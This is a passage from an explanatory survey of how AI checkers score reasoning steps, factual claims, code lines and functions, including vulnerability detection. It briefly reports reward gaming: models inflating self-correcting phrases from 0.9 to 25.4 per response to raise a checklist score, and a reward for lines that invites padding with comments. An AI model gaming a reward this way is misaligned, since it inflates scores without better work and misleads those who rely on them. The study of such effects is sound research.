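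A good solution could include steps 2 and 3 and consider 0 later, so a checker that cannot see later steps should not reject them. The fault appears at step 4, where the conclusion covers every x even though the solution never considers 0. Adding the line "if x is 0, both sides are 0" would supply the missing case, and the conclusion would then have to list both solutions.

Comparing the answer with a reference answer of "0 and 3" would catch this error too. But if the problem had asked for the largest solution, the answer 3 would be correct and the outcome check would miss the error.

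### What first-error labels hide

Suppose the solution continues:

5. The sum of the squares of all the solutions is therefore 3² = 6.

Step 5 relies on the false conclusion in step 4 and adds an arithmetic mistake, because 3² is 9. A first-error label records only step 4. The prefix label for step 5 would be "wrong" whether or not the arithmetic was right, so training on these labels gives no separate signal about the arithmetic. Someone who corrected step 4 and trusted the rest would still have a wrong answer.

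Xie and colleagues counted 1,630 wrong steps in 591 solutions that reached a wrong answer and contained at least one wrong step. Each solution has only one first error, so the other 1,039 wrong steps, or 64%, came later. Some of these were probably consequences of the first error, but the counts do not show how many were independent.

First-error labels also don't record corrections. Suppose step 5 had instead been "But x = 0 also works, so the solutions are 0 and 3." The solution would end correctly, but it would still count as wrong under the prefix rule. Multiplying step probabilities has the same effect. If step 4 has a 10% chance of being correct, no later step can raise the product above 10%.

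Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for such corrections. For each step, their model estimates a break probability, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability, that it resolves an earlier error. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is:

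v × (1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair

Suppose validity v is 1 before step 4, and that step has a break probability of 0.9. Validity then falls to 0.1. If the correction in step 5 has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, validity rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82. Without repair, it would be about 0.10.

A valid state means only that no unresolved error remains. That may be enough for a user who wants to know whether to trust the answer, but a researcher studying how often a model makes mistakes would also need the break probabilities. Evidence about repairs must come mainly from final answers, because PRM800K has no labels after the first error. Gan and colleagues therefore trained on both PRM800K's step labels and final answers. Their model improved on the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% in guiding a search for solutions and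 2.1% in reinforcement learning. These are gains in finding right answers, so they do not directly show that the model recognised repairs.

Rewarding corrections can have side effects. Xie and colleagues found that when one checklist score covered the whole response, the average number of self-correcting phrases per response rose from 0.9 to 25.4. With a separate reward for each step, the average was 14.8. They attribute the increase to models repeatedly rewriting and rechecking their work to raise the score.

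### Premises, types of error and missing steps

Marking the premises of each step turns a list of steps into a graph that links each step to the earlier ones it relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had language models identify these links and then judge each step using its premises. Even open models found about 90% of the premises, and accuracy in identifying errors rose by 6 to 16 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues also describe GraphPRM, a process reward model that learns dependencies between steps from such a graph.

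A premise graph can separate new errors from inherited ones. If 3 were the only solution, the sum of the squares would be 9, so the 6 in step 5 is a new error whatever happened in step 4. But the method depends on finding the links, and a missing link could hide the assumption that makes a step wrong. If a conclusion relies on a chain of five links, and a model finds each with 90% probability independently of the others, it finds all five only 59% of the time.

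A checker can also report what kind of error it has found. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes PathFinder-PRM, a process reward model trained to make two judgments about a step before giving it an overall score. The first covers mathematical errors, such as bad arithmetic or a misapplied formula, and the second covers conflicts with the question or with earlier steps. The model's input is the question and all steps so far, and it processes the step again with both judgments attached to produce the score.

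These categories only roughly match within-unit and cross-unit faults, because step 4 of the equation could count as an invalid inference or as a conflict with the assumption in step 2. Separating the categories also added little to the model's score. On PRMBench, a benchmark of subtle errors with more than 83,000 step labels, the full model scored 67.7. A version that detected errors without separating the two types scored 67.3, while one that gave a single score without detecting errors first scored 64.9. Most of the gain came from checking for errors before rating the step's quality.

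PRMBench also scores different weaknesses separately. PathFinder-PRM scored 73.1 for judging whether steps were factually and mathematically sound and 68.7 for judging whether they were consistent with each other. It scored 61.7 on sensitivity to prerequisites, the conditions that a step needs. Its lowest score was 52.1, for recognising redundant steps. A redundant step may be true and follow from everything before it, so a checker has to judge whether the solution needed it.

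Missing steps are harder still to detect, because the checker needs a record of what should be there. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger model's solution to the same problem as that record. A language model describes the steps in both solutions with 20 types of activity, such as "apply known formula" and "explore edge cases". A program then aligns the two sequences and counts the activities that appear in only one.

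Suppose the stronger model's sequence is "formulate strategy", "simplify expression", "explore edge cases", "conclude", and the other model leaves out the third activity. The alignment has one mismatch. It would have seven if none of the four activities in one sequence matched any of the three in the other. One part of the score is therefore 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

The alignment can show that a solution omits a special case such as x = 0. But it compares only types of activity, so checking x = 1 instead would also count as exploring edge cases. It cannot detect an omission that the stronger model also makes, and it may penalise a good solution that takes a different route. Lee and colleagues also combine the results into one score per response, so the training reward does not identify the missing step. In early training, adding this reward raised the average score on five benchmarks from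 17.2 to 32.5 with one reinforcement learning method but lowered it from 22.3 to 20.8 with another.

### Results on ProcessBench

The following ProcessBench scores are for checkers with about 7 billion parameters, as reported by *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Xiong and colleagues and Pala and colleagues:

| Checker | Main source of its training labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 31.5 |
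| The method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Final answers | 40.2 |
| StepWiser | Rollouts, with reinforcement learning | 61.9 |
| PathFinder-PRM | Human step labels, extended by a language model | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | About 1.5 million automatic annotations | 73.5 |

Most of these are small models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more useful for comparing training methods than for judging what the best models can do in late 2026. Pala and colleagues note that frontier models were already good at finding obvious mistakes. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the label source, because the checkers differ in their underlying models and in how they reach a verdict.

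Scores were lower on harder problems. PathFinder-PRM scored 77.9 on grade-school problems and 59.7 on the most difficult set. The benchmark tests only whether a checker can find the first error, so even a perfect score would not show whether it can find later errors or recognise corrections.

### What outcomes alone can teach

Outcomes may be able to provide what step labels contain, despite the low scores of checkers trained on final answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a result that supports this for reinforcement learning in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They treat the outcome as the sum of the rewards that a solution earns at its steps. The learner sees each of these rewards under process supervision but only their total under outcome supervision.

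The theorem shows that data covering the individual situations and choices well are enough for learning from totals. The data need not include almost every complete solution, of which there are more than a million when each of 20 steps offers two choices. Under this coverage assumption, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

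A small example shows why totals can be so informative. Suppose solutions combine two of three possible steps, a, b and c, and the learner sees these totals:

a + b = 1  
b + c = 0  
a + c = 1

The only rewards that fit are a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so the learner can work out the value of every step without seeing any step's reward. If every solution consisted of a followed by b, the learner would know only the sum of their rewards. That would not matter for learning, because it would never have to choose between a and b.

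Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. One experiment in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* fits this view. It reduced the human labels in PRM800K to one per solution, which recorded whether any step was wrong. A checker trained on these labels almost matched one trained on all the step labels. However, the single label was better than a final-answer check because people had examined the steps to produce it.

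The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Fault detection means determining whether a particular solution contains an error and where, and a learner can earn high rewards without being able to do this. The theorem also takes the outcome reward as given. If a solution with a false step earns full marks, maximising the reward gives the learner no reason to avoid that step. Suppose a model trained only on finding the largest solution of equations such as x² = 3x, where the coefficient of x is positive. Dividing by x without considering x = 0 would then give the right answer every time, however many problems the model practised on.

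## Single factual claims as units

Developers commonly check biographies and news summaries by splitting them into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and comparing each claim with a source. They do this because such texts often have no chain of reasoning to follow and no final answer to compare with a reference. In FActScore, a measure from 2023, a language model splits each sentence into claims, a search program finds relevant passages in a source such as Wikipedia, and a checker decides whether the passages support each claim. The score is the percentage of supported claims.

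Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate splitting with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." It contains four atomic claims:

1. Babbage was French.
2. Babbage was a mathematician.
3. Babbage was a philosopher.
4. Babbage was a food critic.

Suppose the source describes Babbage as an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer. It supports only the second and third of the four claims, so the score is 50%, and the separate verdicts show which claims are unsupported. A single verdict on the whole sentence would only be "unsupported".

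Verifying each factual claim separately requires many checks. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) notes that FActScore's biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 atomic claims. Comparing each claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

### An ill-defined unit

The score depends on how the splitter divides the sentence. Wanner and colleagues describe several ways in which a split can go wrong. With the same source as before, the Babbage sentence could receive any of these scores:

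| Split | Claims about Babbage | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | French; mathematician; philosopher; food critic | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Too coarse | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Incomplete | Mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| With an addition | The four original claims; engineer | 3 of 5 | 60% |

In the last row, the splitter added a claim about engineering that is not in the sentence. Because the claim is true, it raises the sentence's score.

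Real splitters also produce different numbers of claims from the same text. Wanner and colleagues applied six methods to the same biographies, which 12 language models had written. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) reports an average of 20.2 claims per biography with one earlier method and 32.9 with another. Both methods give a language model a short instruction and some examples, but only the second tells it to split as much as possible. The same biographies also received different FActScores depending on the splitter.

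There is no agreed rule for when a claim is small enough. Gunjal and Durrett point out that a claim about winning a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships could remain whole or become three claims, about the medal, the event and the date. Wanner and colleagues looked for a stricter rule in the work of Bertrand Russell, who defined an atomic fact as a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. For each biography, their splitter produced an average of 42.3 claims that followed from the original sentences, while the other methods produced between 20.0 and about 32. But this count favours finer splits by design, so it does not show that finer claims are easier to check.

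Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, instead trained a splitter partly on whether its claims led a particular checker to the right verdict. They compared it with other splitters on six test sets. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to each type of verdict:

| Splitter | Average claims per text | Macro-F1 |
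|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.8 |
| The trained splitter | 8.14 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.9 |

Scores were highest in the middle of the range of claim counts, but DyDecomp also used different models, so the number of claims may not explain its lower score. VeriScore and the trained splitter produced almost the same number of claims, so the two-point gap between them probably comes from the claims' content.

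### Claims that lose their context

Cutting a claim out of a text can change its meaning. In Gunjal and Durrett's example, the claim about the 1986 medal refers to Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, only as "she". Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about another Ann Jansson could seem to confirm the claim.

They propose using molecular facts, which are claims with just enough context to stand alone. A molecular fact has to meet two criteria:

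- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim must mean what it meant in the original text.
- **Minimality:** among the versions that meet the first criterion, it should be the one that the most documents fully support.

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify who won the medal. If the claim also included her date of birth and club, a document that confirmed the medal without giving her date of birth would no longer fully support it.

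Gunjal and Durrett tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic claims and 74.7% for molecular facts. A simpler prompt for adding context reached 76.2%. However, in a sample of 25 claims, it added unnecessary information to 56%, compared with 24% for molecular facts. The checker got most claims that the sources did not support wrong even with molecular facts, which raised accuracy on these claims from 22.4% to 38.8%.

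Adding too much context can make a checker reject a correct claim. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, "The album was released in 2018" is rewritten to name the album and call it a compilation. If a source gives the release date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker may reject the claim although the date is right. They tested 812 claims against evidence written to leave out such details. Unnecessary additions caused this problem in 1.7% of claims with one rewriting method and 9.6% with another.

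Rewriting a claim this way enlarges the unit, because the verdict also covers the added detail. A developer could instead enlarge the view by showing the checker the surrounding text but asking only whether the date is right.

Adding context to a claim does not always make checking more accurate. When Tang and colleagues added context to the claims in their own benchmark, the accuracy of the language model GPT-4 did not change, and that of smaller checkers stayed the same or fell by up to 1.4 percentage points. They suggest that models can often infer the context when the documents used to check a claim are already about the right subject. They still expect added context to help a system find those documents.

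### False accounts made of true statements

Even claims with enough context to stand alone can combine into a false account. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to test whether checkers notice. They illustrate the problem with three events:

- True account: Mike hit Amy, the couple split up, and Amy later saw a film with John.
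- False account: Amy saw a film with John, Mike hit her, and the couple split up.

The false account suggests that Mike hit Amy because she went out with John. All three events happened, but not in that order.

The benchmark has 1,303 source texts, which are either literary texts or transcripts of television series, each with a correct summary. To make the false accounts, a language model, GPT-4o mini, first listed the events of each summary in chronological order. A program then shuffled the list by a chosen amount:

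shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events

In the example, Amy's outing wrongly comes before the other two events, which are in the right order relative to each other. Two of the three pairs are therefore in the wrong order, so the shuffle degree is 0.67. Each summary yielded four false accounts, with shuffle degrees ranging from 0.80–0.90 for the easiest to detect to 0.05–0.15 for the hardest.

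Finally, GPT-4o mini wrote out the shuffled events one at a time, with instructions at each step that the new event took place after everything already in the text. The model also rewrote the true and false accounts using other narrative techniques, such as flashbacks, without changing their meaning. A checker therefore could not succeed simply by rejecting every text that tells events out of order. Two people examined a sample of 200 false accounts and found that at least 98% at each level of difficulty kept the original events intact.

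The researchers measured performance with AUC-ROC, the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen true account a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. No existing checker reached 65%. The table shows four of the results, including one for DoveScore, a new method from the same paper:

| Checker | What it judges | Average AUC-ROC |
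|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | Atomic claims | 50.45% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.23% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Atomic claims and the order of events | 65.25% |

FActScore did little better than guessing. The argument about the two bits predicts this result, since the true and false accounts contain the same claims. The other two sentence-level checkers, both versions of the program SummaC, scored 51.62% and 55.85%.

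Using the whole text as the unit helped, but not enough to make checking reliable. Other whole-text checkers included Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of various sizes, and the best of these scored 63.49%. The smallest scored close to 50%, and measures that count overlapping words scored about 54%. All of these checkers had access to the order of events in both the account and the source, so their errors were what Saldivar and Slivinski call judge failures. The claim-level checkers had exposure failures, because isolated claims leave out the order of events. Language models have improved much since this test, so current ones may do better on whole texts, but not on claims that lack this information.

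DoveScore keeps the small units and adds a check of how they fit together. It separates events from descriptions, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", because only events have an order. After checking each claim, it puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the account. The final score is:

α × (share of events that are correct) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

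Here α is the proportion of claims that are events. If the false account of Amy and Mike also contains the true description of Amy, three of its four claims are events, so α is 0.75. The score is 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, whereas FActScore would give the account 100%.

With the same language model, DoveScore was 14.8 percentage points better than FActScore but only one point better than judging the whole text. On the hardest false accounts, DoveScore scored 57.87%, slightly below GPT-4o mini's 58.57% when judging whole texts. Its main advantage over a single verdict is that it can show which claims are wrong.

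Checking the order of events does not reveal omissions. DoveScore would give full marks to an account that mentioned only the breakup and then the outing with John, because both claims are true and in the right order.

### Links between claims

Claims depend on each other in ways other than order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report in *VeriFact* that existing methods often miss essential context and facts about how things are related. After the split, their system looks for incomplete and missing facts and repairs them before checking begins.

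Some researchers score the logic of a text separately from its claims. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a benchmark that distinguishes whether a claim's content is factual from whether its logical structure is. The benchmark makes this distinction because current systems ignore logical dependencies between facts.

Consider this invented passage:

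1. Dana Reyes played guitar on the album *Northlight*.
2. Kestrel Records released several albums that year.
3. Reyes therefore recorded for Kestrel Records.

All three statements might be true, which would give the passage a perfect claim score. But the third does not follow from the first two, because nothing connects *Northlight* to Kestrel Records. A checker that judged the inference would find this gap. Adding the claim that Kestrel released *Northlight* would close it.

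Here the link between claims is itself a unit, and a checker has to see at least two claims to assess it. A text with 30 claims has 435 pairs, so checking every pair would take a lot of work, and some links involve more than two claims. A practical system would first have to identify which claims depend on each other, much as premise graphs do for mathematical reasoning.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

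Splitting a sentence into single claims can expose an error that a checker might otherwise overlook. One sentence in Tang and colleagues' benchmark states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". It splits into four claims, because it gives the views of both airlines and experts on both weather and labour. In the source, the expert disagrees about labour but accepts that airlines cannot control the weather, so the claim that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported.

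On average, however, splitting made little difference in their 2024 experiments. They split each sentence into two to four claims and accepted it only if the source supported all of them. GPT-4's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the test's cost roughly doubled, from $107 to $212. For seven smaller checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

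Requiring every claim to pass can also increase false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it will reject 19% of true sentences that contain four claims. A majority vote would avoid many of these false alarms, but would also allow a sentence to pass with one false claim among four.

Later results are mixed. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with three parts, in which strong evidence for two parts obscured a contradiction in the third. Checking each part separately and rejecting the whole claim if any part was false gave the right verdict. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) split claims to generate search queries, which helped the system find evidence, but its verdicts did not improve in proportion.

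The evidence the checker sees may explain some of these differences. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. In one condition, a language model received each small claim with sentences that human annotators had selected for it. In another, it received each small claim with all the evidence for the whole rumour. Splitting significantly improved the verdicts on the rumours in the first condition. In the second, it brought no improvement and often made the results worse, including on two other datasets.

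The units were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the view. But the model also received the correct verdict on every small claim, so the gain shows what splitting could achieve under ideal conditions. When Akhter and colleagues replaced the correct verdicts with another model's predictions, errors in those predictions carried over to the final verdict. Predictions that left a claim "unverified" did less harm than confident mistakes.

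### Splits that do not preserve truth

All these methods assume that a sentence is true if its parts are true. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no accepted criterion for when this holds. They suggest defining one in natural logic, a way of reasoning directly with sentences instead of translating them into formulas, and testing existing splitters against that criterion.

A sentence can be false even when every claim split from it is true, because splitting can lose the meaning of words such as "only" and "because". "Only Ana and Ben passed" might become "Ana passed" and "Ben passed", which could both be true even if Carl passed too. "The company dismissed Lee because Lee reported fraud" might become one claim about the dismissal and another about the report. Both could be true even if the company dismissed Lee for another reason. A splitter could add a third claim that the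 report caused the dismissal, but that claim would be as large as the original sentence.

Even a split that preserves truth may not be enough, because a true text can still mislead. Chan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, criticising systems that translate claims into logical formulas and test whether the formulas follow from verified premises. People regularly infer more than the premises support, so a claim can pass this test and still leave readers with a false belief. Kekatos and colleagues accept this as a limit on formal methods but consider it less serious for arithmetic claims.

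Suppose an article reports that a town installed speed cameras in March and that road injuries fell by a fifth that year. Many readers will conclude that the cameras made the roads safer. If injuries fell just as much in neighbouring towns without cameras, that conclusion is poorly supported, but every claim in the article is still true and in the right order. A checker could test the conclusion as a separate claim, but only if someone first predicted that readers would draw it.

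## Lines and functions of code as units

A checker can run a program and test what it does, instead of comparing it with a source as it would a biography or a news summary. But most tests need a complete program, so researchers checking a single line or function need a way to judge code that is unfinished or separated from the rest.

### Verdicts on lines

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained a process reward model that scores every line of a program. They labelled lines using rollouts, as Xiong and colleagues did for mathematical steps. They generated up to 20 completions of the program from the end of a line. If any completed program passed all its unit tests, which compare its results with the expected ones, they labelled the partial program correct (+1). Otherwise, they labelled it incorrect (−1).

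A binary search was used to find the first incorrect line. For a five-line program, the model would start by trying to complete the program from its first three lines. If that succeeded, it would try from the first four. If no completion from those four lines passed, the search would label lines 1 to 3 as +1 and lines 4 and 5 as −1. This takes at most 40 completions instead of 100. The shortcut is sound because any way of finishing the program from the first five lines is also a way of finishing it from the first four. But the labels depend on luck and on the model's ability. If the model can complete a partial program correctly 5% of the time, all 20 attempts will fail in about 36% of cases.

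A label of +1 means that the program can still be completed correctly, which is different from every line so far being right. The following function should calculate an average while ignoring missing values:

```python
def average(values):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v is not None:
            total += v
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

For the values 4, missing and 8, it returns 4 instead of 6, because it counts the missing value. A programmer would probably move `count += 1` inside the condition. But a program that already contains the misplaced line can still end correctly:

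```python
    return total / (count - values.count(None))
```

If one of the 20 completions ends this way, `count += 1` receives +1 and the first −1 goes to `return total / count`, a line the programmer would not have changed. Later code can usually redo earlier work, so a more capable model could complete more partial programs correctly and move the first −1 to a later line.

*RM-RF* (2026) describes earlier work that instead labels lines by altering programs and compiling the altered versions. Compiling alone would miss the error in `average`, because the function is valid code. *BoostAPR* (2026), a system that repairs programs, first scores a whole patch, which is a set of edits to existing code. The score depends on whether the patch can be applied, how many tests the program then passes and how large the edits are. A second reward model then divides the credit among the lines.

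Rewarding lines also gives a model an incentive to write more of them. Dai and colleagues divided each line's reward by the number of lines in the program, so that 100 lines scoring 0.8 each would earn no more than ten such lines. The model could still gain by adding comments, which never prevent a program from being completed, so they labelled comments 0.

Qwen2.5-7B solved 27.5% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench after training with rewards from final tests alone, and 28.5% when line rewards were added. It solved 30.1% when training also used the trained line scorer to initialize the model that predicts future rewards. The gains came from programs longer than 100 tokens. On shorter programs, the line scorer made no difference or slightly hurt results.

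Dai and colleagues used line scores to guide learning more than to verify code. They argued that wrong code is unlikely to pass several unit tests, so checking intermediate steps matters less in programming than in mathematics. That argument depends on how thorough the tests are.

*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) found that outcome signals worked better than line-level ones, but its lines were written reasoning about a program rather than code. People also found these lines hard to judge. Three of its authors each spent 12 hours validating steps, and their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

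### Functions and edits as steps

If every line is a step, a long program can have hundreds of steps. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead asked language models to divide their programs into functions and treated each function as a step. The main function came first, and every function began with a short description of its purpose. *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) uses the same approach and gives an example program whose three steps are `main`, `dijkstra` and `build_graph`.

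The process reward model receives only the program written so far. If `dijkstra` takes data in a different form from what `build_graph` returns, the model can detect the mismatch only when it reaches `build_graph`.

Zhang and colleagues also started with labels based on the fraction of completions that succeeded. Because these labels were noisy, they adjusted them during training so that a model trained on them would better predict whether complete programs passed their tests. The adjustment brings the labels closer to the outcomes but does not identify which function contains an error.

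They used the scores to choose one of eight programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems:

| How the program was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No selection | 77.1% |
| Scores for lines | 78.1% |
| A score for the whole program | 79.4% |
| Scores for functions | 80.9% |

These methods also differ in how their reward models were trained. In a closer comparison, Zhang and colleagues removed the division into functions from their own method, and it solved 80.1%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points, or about one problem. With four weaker models and 454 problems, function scores beat whole-program scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points. But asking for functions also changes how a model writes its program, so the size of the unit may not explain the whole gain. Some solutions to hard problems had only one function, so the function and the whole program were the same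 unit.

A step can also be an edit. *StepPRM-RTL* (Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues, 2026) uses such steps for code that describes digital circuits. Each step pairs a change to the code with the reason for it. In one step for a two-bit counter, the reason is that a reset should return the counter to zero, and the change adds the line that does so.

They could not test partial designs, so they compared them with a reference solution. Part of the training used this target score for each step:

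α × (1 if the step comes from the reference, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × similarity to the reference

Suppose α is 0.5 and the design so far has a similarity of 0.6. A step from the reference scores 0.8, while any other step that leaves the similarity at 0.6 scores 0.3. A correct design that takes a different approach can therefore receive low scores. The process reward model still raised the share of designs written in Verilog that were correct on the first attempt from 78.1% to 85.7%.

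### Repairs in several places

Verdicts on single lines are easiest to interpret when changing one line would fix the program, but many real repairs change more than one. *Fixseeker* (2025) examined about 11,900 repairs of security flaws and found that those with several hunks (continuous blocks of changed lines) outnumbered those with one in every programming language studied, by more than seven to one in Python and Go.

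*Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) collected 372 Java bugs whose repairs had at least two hunks. Of these repairs, 128 (34%) changed more than one file, and one had ten hunks in five files. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) added 32 Python bugs to the collection. Only 65 of the 404 repairs (16%) stayed within a single method. Both collections include only multi-hunk repairs, so they do not show how common such repairs are among all bugs.

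The number of hunks can overstate the number of faulty places, because programmers sometimes tidy up unrelated code in the same change. Some hunks are also needed because of others. *MultiFixer* (2026) describes several patterns, including bugs that need similar repairs in different places and repairs where one change requires others to keep the program consistent. For example, if a programmer corrects a function to return a temperature in kelvin instead of Celsius, every function that uses the result may need to change too.

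Suppose the tests pass only if a repair includes two edits, A and B. If only A is made, the tests fail even though A is correct. Dai and colleagues' labelling method can handle this if B belongs later in the same program, because a completion can add it. But if B belongs earlier in the program, or in a file the model cannot change, every completion may fail. The method would then label the line containing A as −1 because of a fault elsewhere.

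*MultiMend* (2025) reports that repairing one hunk is sometimes enough to pass all the tests, because developers do not always write tests for every related hunk. A label based on those tests would mark an incomplete repair as correct. This weakens the argument that unit tests make checking the steps less important.

### Judging functions alone

Function-level checking has a long history in computer security, where researchers train detectors to find vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined whether a function alone contains enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. They found 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning in leading journals and conferences from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 88% treated the task as deciding whether a given function contains a vulnerability.

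One of their examples is a function that divides data into equal parts. The relevant part works like this simplified version:

```c
int part_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
        return -1;  /* not an even split */
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder after division. If `input_size` is 12 and `num_splits` is 3, the remainder is 0 and the function returns 4. If `num_splits` is 5, the remainder is 2 and the function reports that an even split is impossible. If `num_splits` is 0, calculating the remainder requires dividing by zero, so the program crashes during the check.

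Whether an attacker can cause this crash depends on the code that calls the function. One program might reject 0 before the call, while another might take `num_splits` directly from a file that a stranger supplied. The function is identical in both programs, but only the second is vulnerable. A checker that sees only the function has to give the same verdict in both cases, as in the example of the two bits.

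Risse and colleagues describe this as the difference between manifest and latent bugs, a distinction from earlier work on program analysis. A manifest bug does not depend on how other code calls the function, while a latent bug causes a failure only if the calling code meets certain conditions. The division bug above is latent, but it would be manifest if the function itself set `num_splits` to 0 just before dividing.

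To find out how common each kind is, Risse and colleagues took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently examined all 300, which took more than 150 hours, and confirmed that 151 were vulnerable. Many of the wrong labels arose because the datasets treat every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, including those changed only to accommodate the fix.

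None of the 151 vulnerabilities could be identified from the function alone, so the true share of confirmed vulnerabilities in these datasets that can be is probably below about 2%. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 52% of the vulnerabilities depended on what another function did, and 40% to 47% depended on the values passed to the function. Others depended on global variables, type definitions or the computer running the program. The two researchers agreed on 98% of these judgements about context.

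They also took 90 functions labelled secure, tried to invent a realistic program in which each would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. Asking "Could this function ever be vulnerable?" instead would not help much, because the answer is nearly always yes.

Despite this, detectors had achieved high scores on the same datasets. To see how, Risse and colleagues trained a simple program on how often each word appeared in a function, without any information about the order of the words. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged functions that are labelled vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags:

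| Dataset | Best published detector | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On the first two datasets, word counts scored nearly as well as the best detectors, so high scores there are not evidence that the detectors recognized the flaws themselves. A detector could score well by learning, for instance, which function names are common in code labelled vulnerable. The published detectors may not have worked that way, and on DiverseVul word counts did much worse.

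A function-level detector might still help decide which functions to examine first. Code that copies data from the internet into memory deserves more attention than code that formats a date, even if neither can be judged alone. Such a ranking would estimate risk without labeling any particular function vulnerable.

Risse and colleagues suggest other alternatives to a yes-or-no verdict. A detector could decline to judge functions that depend on missing context, though it would then decline nearly every vulnerable one. It could also state the condition for a failure, such as "crashes if `num_splits` is 0", and a second check could then look for calling code that allows this. The study covered mainly C programs, so the proportions may differ in other languages.

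### Where a flaw is repaired and where it shows

A flaw can span several functions, so even a checker that sees the whole program may have no single function to flag. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, studied 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. In 24.3% of them, programmers repaired a different function from the one where the flaw took effect. The path between the two included 2.8 functions on average, counting both ends.

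In one video decoder, a function reads item `ndeclevels - 1` of a list. If `ndeclevels` is 0, the function tries to read item −1, which is outside the list. Programmers fixed this by adding a check for 0 to the function that calls this one. Either function could be chosen as the faulty one, depending on whether someone is looking for the line that misbehaves or the place to repair. Datasets usually label only the repaired function as vulnerable.

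Some flaws are omissions, with no incorrect line to identify. For example, a function may never release memory it no longer needs, even though every line does its job correctly. Li and colleagues had to assign these flaws a location by convention, and chose the function's last executed statement, which was often `return`.

They then tested five function-level detectors, adjusting each to flag 80% of vulnerable functions. The average F1 score was 18.7 percentage points lower when the target was the function where the flaw took effect than when it was the repaired function. But the detectors also flagged 76% to 82% of the functions that counted as safe, so they hardly distinguished safe functions from vulnerable ones. A detector that flagged 80% of functions at random would show a similar gap in F1, because a smaller share of functions counted as vulnerable when the target was the function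 where the flaw took effect. The results are therefore better evidence that all five detectors performed poorly than that one target is harder to find.

### Adding context

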